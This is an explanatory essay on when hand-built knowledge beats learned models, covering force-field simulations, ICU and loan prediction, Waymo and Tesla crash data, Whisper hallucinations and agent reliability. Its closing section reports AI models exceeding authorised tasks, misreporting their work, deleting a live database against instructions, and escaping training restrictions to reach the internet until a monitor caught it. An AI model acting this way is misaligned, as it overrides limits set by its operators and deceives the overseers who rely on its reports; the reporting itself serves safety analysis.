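Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025), in *The dark side of the forces*, measure this kind of error with the Jacobian J, a table of how much each force component changes when each atom moves slightly in each direction. If the forces come from an energy, J is symmetric: moving atom 1 changes the force on atom 2 exactly as moving atom 2 changes the force on atom 1. Their measure is the relative size of the part that breaks this symmetry:

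λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖

Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value is 0 for forces that conserve energy and 1 for forces with no conservative part. For model B it is 0.004, the same value Bigi and colleagues found for their best direct-force model of water. Water simulated with that model gains energy much more slowly than the particle in the example, because the model's errors don't always push atoms in the direction they are already moving.

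### Water that heats itself

Bigi and colleagues trained two network designs on the same quantum calculations for liquid water. Each design had one version that derives forces from an energy and another that predicts forces directly. They then ran simulations at a target temperature of 300 K (27°C) with a weak thermostat, which nudges the atoms' speeds towards the target.

| Design | Source of forces | Average force error (meV/Å) | Average temperature in the simulation |
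|---|---|---|---|
| PET | Energy | 19 | 300.3 K |
| PET | Direct | 25 | 312.8 K |
| SOAP-BPNN | Energy | 41 | 300.5 K |
| SOAP-BPNN | Direct | 112 | 1.2 million K |

In the middle two rows, the direct version of PET has a much smaller force error than the energy-based version of SOAP-BPNN, but only SOAP-BPNN keeps the right temperature. A developer choosing between them by ordinary test error would have picked the wrong model.

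Comparing the two versions of PET is less conclusive, because the direct version's force error is about 30% higher, which a careful tester might have noticed. Switching to direct prediction also removed more than energy conservation. When software derives forces from an energy, the force on an atom also depends on its neighbours' surroundings, so it takes in information from farther away than a direct prediction does.

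Without a thermostat, the direct version of PET heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). At that rate, water at room temperature would pass its normal boiling point after about 10 picoseconds, or 1% of a one-nanosecond simulation. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model, heated it about ten times as fast. ORB was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on this water data. But it was among the top models on several materials benchmarks at the time, and it was more accurate than MACE-MP-0 and SevenNet, two energy-based models that kept the temperature stable.

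The tests for non-conservation are also imperfect. EquiformerV2, another direct-force model, had a slightly higher λ than ORB (0.017 against 0.015) but heated the water only about as fast as PET. Bigi and colleagues also moved one water molecule around a closed loop and added up the work. PET's direct forces did 132 meV of work, about five times the typical thermal energy at 300 K, while ORB's did only 15 meV. A tester who relied on that loop would have ranked ORB as safer than PET. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) recommends testing both the work around closed loops and the energy drift in a simulation.

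A stronger thermostat can hide the heating. One that acts on each atom separately brought the average temperature to within 1 K of the target, but it slowed the movement of molecules about fivefold. The simulation then has to run longer, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces. A thermostat that adjusts all the atoms together disturbs their movement less. With ORB, it held the overall average at 301 K, but the hydrogen atoms were at 336 K and the oxygen atoms at 230 K.

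### Why rotation is easier to learn

Bigi and colleagues did not test the removal of rotational symmetry themselves. They cite earlier work, including a 2024 study led by Langer, which found that models that learn rotation from augmented data give accurate results, with effects on physical properties that are negligible or easy to control. Their own simulations support this, because the models they tested cover all four combinations:

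| | Forces derived from an energy | Forces predicted directly |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation built in | MACE-MP-0, SevenNet: stable | EquiformerV2: heats up |
| Rotation learned | PET: stable | PET (direct version), ORB: heats up |

Building in rotation did not prevent the heating, and leaving it out did not cause it.

Rotational symmetry is easy to learn because each example yields many others. If researchers know the forces on a molecule, they know them for every rotated copy without another quantum calculation. They can also check a finished model by rotating its input and comparing the outputs. Energy conservation is harder to teach because it is a relation between the derivatives of the forces, so researchers can't produce new examples of it by transforming the inputs. Training a network to keep the matrix of these derivatives symmetric would require computing the matrix, which takes up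 to three extra evaluations per atom, or up to 576 for each arrangement in one water simulation with 192 atoms.

Bigi and colleagues think that atomic modelling may be approaching a "bitter-lesson moment", at least for some geometric symmetries. They also expect the heating to become less severe as models and datasets grow, because the true forces conserve energy and a more accurate model predicts forces closer to the true ones. But the PET example shows that even a small error can cause problems over many steps.

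### Using both kinds of force

Bigi and colleagues recommend that models still predict energy but use direct forces to save time. A developer first trains the network to predict forces directly, then fine-tunes it so that the gradient of its energy also gives accurate forces. In their tests, this matched the accuracy of an energy-based model in about a third of the training time.

The finished network can supply both kinds of force. The simulation uses the direct forces, which are quicker to compute, at every step and corrects them with the energy-derived forces every eighth step. This was 18–19% slower than using direct forces alone, whereas deriving the forces from the energy at every step was 92–93% slower. The overall temperature and the separate temperatures of hydrogen and oxygen were essentially the same as in the fully energy-based simulation. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural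 Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) develops a similar scheme and adds a rewind step for when the two kinds of force disagree.

This kind of hybrid is encouraging for anyone who wants both scale and reliability. It does most of its computation with an unconstrained learned model and applies the exact law often enough to stop errors from building up.

Researchers disagree about whether direct forces need this correction. *ADAPT* (2025) argues that a direct-force model can be usable if it is accurate enough, and reports that its own model was better than an energy-based one at relaxation, the search for a stable arrangement of atoms. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) argues that drift limits direct forces to simulations too short for realistic use. Both could be right, since relaxation needs only a good final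 arrangement, while errors in a long simulation accumulate. But direct forces can also fail at relaxation. When Bigi and colleagues set strict criteria for relaxing liquid water, ORB succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with 83% for MACE-MP-0 and 88% for SevenNet.

Developers of leading models have largely kept energy conservation or returned to it, but they still disagree about whether to build in rotational symmetry. Meta's UMA models, released in 2025, first learn to predict forces directly and then switch to deriving them from energy. ORB's developers released their third version in both direct and energy-derived forms. On Matbench Discovery, a public ranking of models for crystals, Lysogorskiy and colleagues found in November 2026 that the highest scorers included TACE and EquiformerV3, which build in rotational symmetry. A version of PET, which learns the symmetry instead, was within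 2% of the best score. This shows that a model can be competitive without built-in rotational symmetry, but it is weak evidence about the effect of building it in, because the ranking covers only bulk inorganic crystals and the models differ in much more than their treatment of rotation.

The computation required used to be a good reason to leave rotational symmetry out of a model. Lysogorskiy and colleagues explain that the standard way of combining rotating quantities takes a number of operations that grows with the fifth power of the angular detail. Newer methods reduce this to the third power and keep the symmetry exact. The paper concludes that the computation required no longer justifies abandoning exact symmetry, although an unconstrained network may still be easier to train.

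### Symmetry and scale

If the bitter lesson applies to rotation, the advantage of building it in should shrink as computation grows. This happened with image recognition, where Brooks had thought it pedantic to make a network learn the symmetry of convolution from data. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, report the opposite for atoms. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures and fitted the error to

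Error = A / Cᵞ,

where C is the training computation and A is a constant. A larger exponent γ means that the error falls faster as computation grows.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | γ | Extra computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Not built in | 0.14 | About 130 times |
| EGNN | Exact, using vectors | 0.17 | About 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Exact, using distances and angles | 0.26 | About 15 times |
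| eSEN | Exact, using finer angular detail | 0.40 | About 6 times |

On these figures, the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN widens with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to train the unconstrained network to handle rotation by penalising inconsistent outputs across five rotated copies of each example. This made each training step take about six times as much computation and left γ unchanged. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting but again did not raise γ above 0.14. They conclude that developers should not leave symmetry for a model to learn on its own, especially at large scale.

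This is the strongest evidence in this field against a simple reading of the bitter lesson, but it is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Three of the four networks obey rotational symmetry exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40. Adding exact symmetry in its simplest form raised γ by only 0.03, and most of the improvement came from other differences among the networks that had it. eSEN also improved faster with scale when it used finer angular detail, although its symmetry was exact at every setting. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a better representation of geometry, which people also designed, rather than from the symmetry itself.

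The study also left out some of the strongest competitors. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh excluded standard transformers because they were unstable in training, and did not test the pre-training method behind ORB. Each model had to fit on a single graphics processor, so the trend may not continue at industrial scale. They also mention an earlier study by Brehmer and colleagues, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), in which unconstrained networks with augmented data matched symmetric ones on a different geometric task, given enough computation. All these results concern average error, and the water simulations show that a lower average error does not guarantee a stable simulation.

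### When the world changes

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that human knowledge matters most in fields where the rules change, such as medicine, finance and policy. In this shifting regime, he expects simple models with expert-chosen variables to be more reliable, because a large model also learns patterns that soon stop being true. He calls the bitter lesson a "Stable Regime theorem", meaning that scale wins where the rules are fixed and data are plentiful, as in board games and protein folding. He does not prove this claim, which is empirical despite the word "theorem". The paper is a single-author preprint from the Charité hospital in Berlin.

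Lukas's main test uses records of 68,546 stays in intensive care. He trained two models on stays from 2008–2014 to predict which patients would die in hospital, then tested them on later years without retraining. One was a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, that used nine variables chosen by experts, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. The other was a neural network that used every numeric variable in the records. He scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

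| Model | 2008–2014 (training data) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, nine variables | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network, all numeric variables | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

Lukas emphasises that the network's score fell by 0.194 between the first and last periods, while the regression's rose slightly. But the network still scored higher in both later periods, by 0.024 and 0.021. He calls the regression the winner because he defines winning in the shifting regime as losing less performance, even if the other model remains more accurate.

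The fall also combines overfitting with the effect of changes in the hospital. Lukas measured the score of 0.954 on the patients the network had learned from, so part of the fall would have appeared even on new patients from the same years. He does not report a score for such patients, but if it had been 0.77, overfitting would account for 0.184 of the fall and changes in the hospital for only 0.010. Between the two later periods, which neither model had trained on, the network improved by 0.020 and the regression by 0.023. This suggests that changes over time affected both in much the same way.

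The experiment also changed two things at once, the variables and the type of model. Giving the network only the nine expert variables, and the regression all the variables, would show which change mattered. Expert choice also doesn't guarantee good variables. One of the nine is the length of the stay in intensive care, which nobody knows until the stay is over, so the formula could not have warned a doctor on the first day.

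Stability still has some value for a safety argument. The regression's training score predicted its later performance to within 0.02, while a hospital that trusted the network's training score would have badly misjudged how the network would perform. However, the hospital could have avoided most of that error by testing the network on patients kept out of training.

Lukas's loan data support his argument better. He trained models on loans from 2011–2012 to predict defaults and tested them on loans issued up to 2016. A transformer's score fell from 0.720 in training to 0.681 on the last group of loans. A regression with eight expert-chosen variables improved over the same period, and his figures imply that it scored at least 0.694 on that last group. The regression was therefore more stable and slightly more accurate. One of its variables was the loan's interest rate, which already reflects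 the lender's estimate of the risk.

He also compares simple and complex models in 15 published domains, and reports that an index of domain stability identified the winner in 13. That count depends heavily on how he defines winning. He classes ten of the domains as shifting and credits simple models with eight wins there, but in his table's scores on shifted data, simple models lead in six, tie in one and trail in three. He fairly describes the exercise as exploratory. His stable domains include weather forecasting, where the comparison of learned and physics-based models on record-breaking events is much less one-sided than it appears in his table.

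### What is worth building in

Lukas would rely on human knowledge most where the world keeps changing. Rezende suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, which implies almost the opposite. The experiments on atoms fit Rezende's view better. Energy conservation is valuable in a domain that never changes, partly because the law is exact and holds for materials that nobody has simulated. An expert's list of risk factors may also help when conditions change, but it can become outdated, as a learned pattern can.

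Knowledge seems most worth building into a model when it is exact, it is hard to learn from examples, and small violations of it add up over many steps. Energy conservation has all three properties. Rotational symmetry is exact but lacks the other two, and some of the best models leave it out, so exactness alone is not enough. Most facts about roads or patients are not exact, so this supports only a narrow exception to the bitter lesson.

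Where engineers put the knowledge also matters. Direct-force models can violate another exact rule, that the forces inside an isolated group of atoms add up to zero. ORB's developers fixed this by subtracting the total force after each prediction, which takes almost no computation. A similar fix for energy works badly. Bigi and colleagues rescaled the atoms' speeds after every step to keep the total energy constant. The simulation no longer ran away, but hydrogen and oxygen settled at different temperatures when they should have reached the same one. A check on the total energy would have missed this error.

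Even a physical law built into a model holds only under certain conditions. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) tested a network that derived its forces from an energy but used only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When one atom replaced another on the list of neighbours, the energy could jump, so the simulation failed to conserve energy even though the formula was correct. A smooth version of the list solved the problem. The developers could find this fault by running a simulation and checking whether the total energy stayed constant, as the law requires. Engineers have no comparable check for most of what a driving system or a medical model learns.

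## Reliability in use: driving, transcription and software agents

Systems in everyday use meet cases that nobody picked for a test, so their records are better evidence about rare failures than benchmark scores. But they are poor evidence about causes, because companies don't publish results for two versions of a product that differ only in how much people wrote by hand, and rival products also differ in their sensors, users and operating locations.

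### What people write into a driving system

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mostly learned system. One network merges the input from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A second, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path for the car. The three can be trained together, as in Tesla's end-to-end design, but they also produce explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check.

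Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the car uses a detailed map as one more input alongside its sensors. It also describes a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer is similar to the braking supervisor described earlier.

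Less of Waymo's system is hand-specified than one might expect from a company that argues against pure end-to-end driving. Waymo says its large models learn what matters from data "rather than brittle human priors", a view close to Sutton's. Software keeps the map up to date, so the map is more like an extra sensor than a rule. The validation layer is also partly learned. The clearest hand-specified knowledge is the laws and physical limits that this layer enforces, and the types of object and road feature in the explicit lists.

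Tesla relies on cameras, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long dismissed lidar and detailed maps as unnecessary. Tesla has published much less than Waymo about what checks the output of its end-to-end network. But it restricts its driverless taxis to chosen areas, and that boundary is a hand-written rule about where the network is good enough.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate and a car has no refresh button. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. The most useful evidence for his view would be how often the validation layer overrules the network and how often it is right to do so, but Waymo reports neither figure in its two accounts of the design.

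### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human driving in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most:

| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
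| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In the last row, Waymo had about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (about nine crashes), Waymo's rate would be 85% below the human rate.

Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

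The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles and 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

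Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because IIHS also counted crashes that damaged only property, did not adjust for streets in the same way, and used data that end in 2024. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the study's average human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, which is too few to support a conclusion.

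Peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers also found fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. A later one covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study, covering 25.3 million miles, that tested whether Waymo benefits mainly from driving new cars. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and still 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars with modern driver aids.

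The improvement varies by type of crash. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They also had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169. Many of the front-to-rear crashes are probably other drivers running into the back of a Waymo car, which better driving by the Waymo car can only partly prevent.

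Deaths are harder to assess. American drivers cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is better than average. Waymo's entire record is barely longer than that. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the record covers a limited set of roads.

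Even so, this is a large improvement in tail performance by a mostly learned system, and it is measured in injuries rather than average error. Supporters of the bitter lesson can fairly cite it as evidence, but so can supporters of hand-written checks, because each of Waymo's proposed paths has to pass the validation layer.

### Tesla's crash record

Tesla's first safety report on its driverless taxis covers about 5 million kilometres driven up to 18 October 2026. According to the Russian article *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026), the company reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four airbag crashes over the same distance.

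That distance is about 3.11 million miles. With no injury crashes over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as about one per million miles, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is roughly a third of the human rate that Tesla assumes, which is encouraging. But Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles is also below that limit, so these figures don't show which company's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile.

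Eight months earlier, Fortune (2026) had reached a very different conclusion, counting 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. That is four times the human rate based on Tesla's own figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles, and eight times the human rate based on a federal estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

Fortune's comparison is probably too harsh on Tesla, because companies report bumps that ordinary drivers would not. If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, about three would count, compared with 1.6 expected from the federal estimate. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Tesla's share may be higher than 22%, though, because the federal reporting rules changed in 2025 to exclude more minor incidents.

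Later crash reports support the view that most incidents are minor. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* found 43 reports for Tesla's driverless taxi service in the federal file, with a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* gives the highest speed as 29 mph. However, one would also expect low speeds from a service that stays off highways. AutoGuide adds that Tesla's 3.11 million miles exclude miles driven with a safety monitor in the car.

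One of the 43 cars drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had used the example of a puddle to argue that driving decisions are too subtle for written rules. A rule might not have helped this car either, because applying it would still have required judging the water's depth.

Tesla has far more data from cars in which a human driver supervises the system. *5 млн км без единой аварии* repeats the claim that these cars have covered more than 16 billion kilometres and that the system is seven times safer than human driving. But the safety figure measures the system and the driver together. The driver may prevent crashes that the system alone would have caused, and may also use it mainly on easy roads. On the other hand, IIHS notes that supervising a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much.

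Tesla's data may also be incomplete. A letter on Senator Markey's website points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's driving systems was reportedly engaged, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

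### Why the crash rates don't settle the argument

Suppose the next few years show that Waymo's cars are clearly safer than Tesla's. Any of the differences in this table might be the reason:

| | Waymo | Tesla's driverless taxis | Tesla with a supervising driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Driving network | Learned, with explicit objects and a separate check | Learned, end to end | Learned, end to end |
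| Distance | 271.3 million miles | 3.11 million miles | About 10 billion miles |
| Roads | Mapped city streets | Chosen low-speed streets and car parks | Wherever the owner drives |
| Human driver in the car | No | No | Yes |

Lidar is the most important confounder. It measures distance directly, whereas a camera-based system has to infer distance from images that may not contain enough information. Lidar could therefore make a car much safer even if nobody had written any facts about roads into its software. Waymo also has remote staff who can send a car guidance in uncertain situations, and a longer history of driverless operation to learn from.

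Waymo is well placed to separate these effects because it already has a detailed simulator. It could replay the same dangerous situations with the validation layer on and off, with and without the map, and with cameras alone. If the layer prevented many collisions and caused few, that would be good evidence that hand-specified limits make a learned driver safer. Simulators have errors, so Waymo would also need to check a sample of overrides from real driving.

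According to IIHS, companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail for researchers to calculate a crash rate. Researchers cannot make even a basic comparison between designs until other companies do the same.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognition is a purer case of Sutton's lesson, because OpenAI's Whisper does not use the hand-written dictionaries of older recognisers. Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences with no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. This is a new kind of failure, since the older recognisers' errors were misheard words.

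In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues measured how often Whisper invents text, using more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for studying aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, or nearly four in every 1,000 clips, because they described violence, made up associations between people or things, or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses, so people who struggle to speak are more exposed to the problem.

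Koenecke and colleagues also tested services from other companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and found no comparable invented text. Those services had also learned from data, which suggests that the fault was particular to Whisper's design or training and not inevitable in learned recognisers. But the researchers tested them on the clips where Whisper had already failed, and so would have missed any text they invented on other clips. The comparison therefore probably makes the other services look more reliable than they are.

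Invented sentences barely raise a recogniser's word error rate. If 1,000 clips contain 25 words each and ten of the transcripts gain an invented ten-word sentence, that adds 100 errors across 25,000 words, which raises the rate by 0.4 percentage points. A recogniser that invented nothing but misheard an extra 1% of words would score worse, though a doctor might well prefer it. For a recording with no speech, the rate is undefined, because it is calculated by dividing the number of errors by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero.

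Researchers therefore test recognisers on noise, music and silence, and count how often they write anything:

| Model | Test | Clips with invented text | After the researchers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Barański and colleagues, 2025 | 40.3% | – |
| Whisper small | Aparin and colleagues, 2026 | 72.6% | 14.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Aparin and colleagues, 2026 | 86.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR | Noise clips, 2026 | 25.2% | – |
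| Seed-ASR | Noise clips, 2026 | 25.2% | – |
| FunASR | Noise clips, 2026 | 29.3% | – |

The second and third rows come from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's test, the larger Whisper model invented text more often than the smaller one, although it is more accurate on speech. This is weak evidence of inverse scaling, because it covers only one pair of models and OpenAI trained the two on different data. The larger model's rate of invented text was 40.3% on one test and 86.9% on another, so the rates depend heavily on the choice of sounds and can't be used to predict how often the model would invent text in a hospital.

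The last three rows are from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose title refers to whispered speech, not OpenAI's model. Newer recognisers from other developers still wrote text for at least a quarter of the paper's noise clips. The paper's own model, trained to recognise uncertain signals, wrote text for 4.5% of them.

The successful fixes mostly involve more learning. Aparin and colleagues find the internal signals that accompany a hallucination and push them in the opposite direction while the model runs. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrains the few attention heads that contribute most to the problem. This removes over 80% of hallucinations on non-speech audio without making speech recognition less accurate. Developers can apparently reduce hallucinations with further training if the cause is a defect in the original training.

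*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) offers a hand-written fix, a list of the phrases Whisper invents most often, which software can then delete. Many are fillers and lines typical of video subtitles. Such a list works because Whisper often invents the same phrases. It would probably miss an invented sentence about violence or medication, which may appear only once, and it would occasionally delete words that someone really said.

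The rule that a recording without speech should produce no text is exact and takes no expertise to state. Applying it requires detecting speech, and the best speech detectors are also learned. An older design could have had the same problem. Harpy could output only sentences that its grammar permitted, but given the sound of an air conditioner, it might have chosen whichever of them fitted best. It could not have produced a violent sentence unless somebody had put the words into its grammar.

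### Success half the time and four times in five

Software agents are language models that use tools to complete multi-step tasks, such as fixing a program. METR, a research organisation that tests them, measures the length of each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time (the 50% time horizon) and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

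Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original set of tasks in late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, tested on a revised set in 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

METR fits a curve in which success declines with the logarithm of task length. One can write it as

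odds of success = (H / t)ᵏ,

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k is a measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on k. It is about 10.7 for Opus 4.5, which makes k about 0.58. For Mythos Preview the ratio is at least 5.2, so k is at most about 0.84.

A better model mainly increases H, which moves both horizons to longer tasks. The horizons would move closer together only if k rose a lot, and k stays low because a task's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. An agent may fail at a ten-minute task that depends on a detail it misreads and succeed at a five-hour task of routine work. The gap will therefore stay wide as long as the tasks that are hard for an agent differ from those that are hard for a person, even if the agent's average performance improves.

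The same curves support the opposite reading equally well. On tasks of about three hours, Opus 4.5 would have succeeded 56% of the time, and Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time. On 27-minute tasks, success rose from 80% to at most about 95%, so up to three quarters of the failures disappeared. The task sets differ, so the comparison is approximate, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be an artefact. It took less than six months, and there is no sign that it came from people writing facts about software into the models.

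Software agents benefit from hand-written tools. A compiler rejects an invalid program every time, and an agent can run a test suite to check whether a change has broken something. Progress may be slower in work without such exact feedback.

Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for safety. If the fitted curves held at higher success rates, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time would be about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and at most 4 minutes for Mythos Preview. These extrapolations are unreliable, because METR has little data on such short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort them. But they illustrate that an agent with a long 50% horizon can still be far from dependable.

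### The same task five times

METR's time horizons combine two kinds of failure. One agent with an 80% success rate may always solve the same four tasks out of five, while another may have an 80% chance on every task. The first agent's failures are much easier to predict. If each agent tries every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80% of tasks, while the second does so on only 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

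Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors.

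If p is an agent's success rate on a task, the consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the example, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues measured robustness by comparing accuracy before and after they reworded the instructions, changed data formats or made tools fail. To measure predictability, they asked each agent how confident it was and compared its stated confidence with its results.

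Over two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose substantially. The parts moved differently:

- **Consistency** remained low. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- **Robustness** to broken tools and altered formats was already high, but many models still did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions.
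- **Calibration** improved noticeably. Agents' ability to tell their own successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.
- **Violations** of the airline's rules became much less frequent in the newest models.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not automatically bring reliability. Their evidence is good on rewording and on GAIA's confidence scores but less convincing on consistency. An agent that never solves a task gets a perfect consistency score for it. If its successor solves the same task 70% of the time, the score falls from 1 to 0.16, even though the newer agent is better. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from models that used to fail a task every time and now often solve it. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem,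 which may also be true. Reporting consistency only for tasks that an agent usually solves would help separate the two explanations.

The study has other limits. Two benchmarks are a small sample of what agents do, and with 26 airline tasks, a single task changes the score by almost 4 percentage points. Another language model judged the rule violations. Rabanser and colleagues sensibly left violations out of the overall score, because a good average could have hidden rare catastrophic ones.

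None of the agents was tested both with and without added hand-written domain knowledge. But the most common violation in τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which ordinary code could often prevent by recalculating the sum before any money moves. An airline defines its own fare rules, so people can state them completely, which makes them more like the rules of chess than facts about a road.

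### Staying within scope

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and sometimes misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

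The model had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An agent that keeps going will probably finish longer tasks and so have a longer time horizon, but it can also continue when it should have asked first. Neither Rai nor Mint gives a failure rate, so the case is evidence that the two measures can diverge, but it doesn't establish how often the model exceeded its authority.

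Developers can enforce some limits outside the model. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant could not have done this if its account had lacked permission to delete anything. Engineers specify permissions by hand and can test them separately from the model, and the permissions apply however the model reasons.

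Restrictions on an agent can also have gaps, and a capable agent may find them. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model was in training under restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. The model got round them through a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later.
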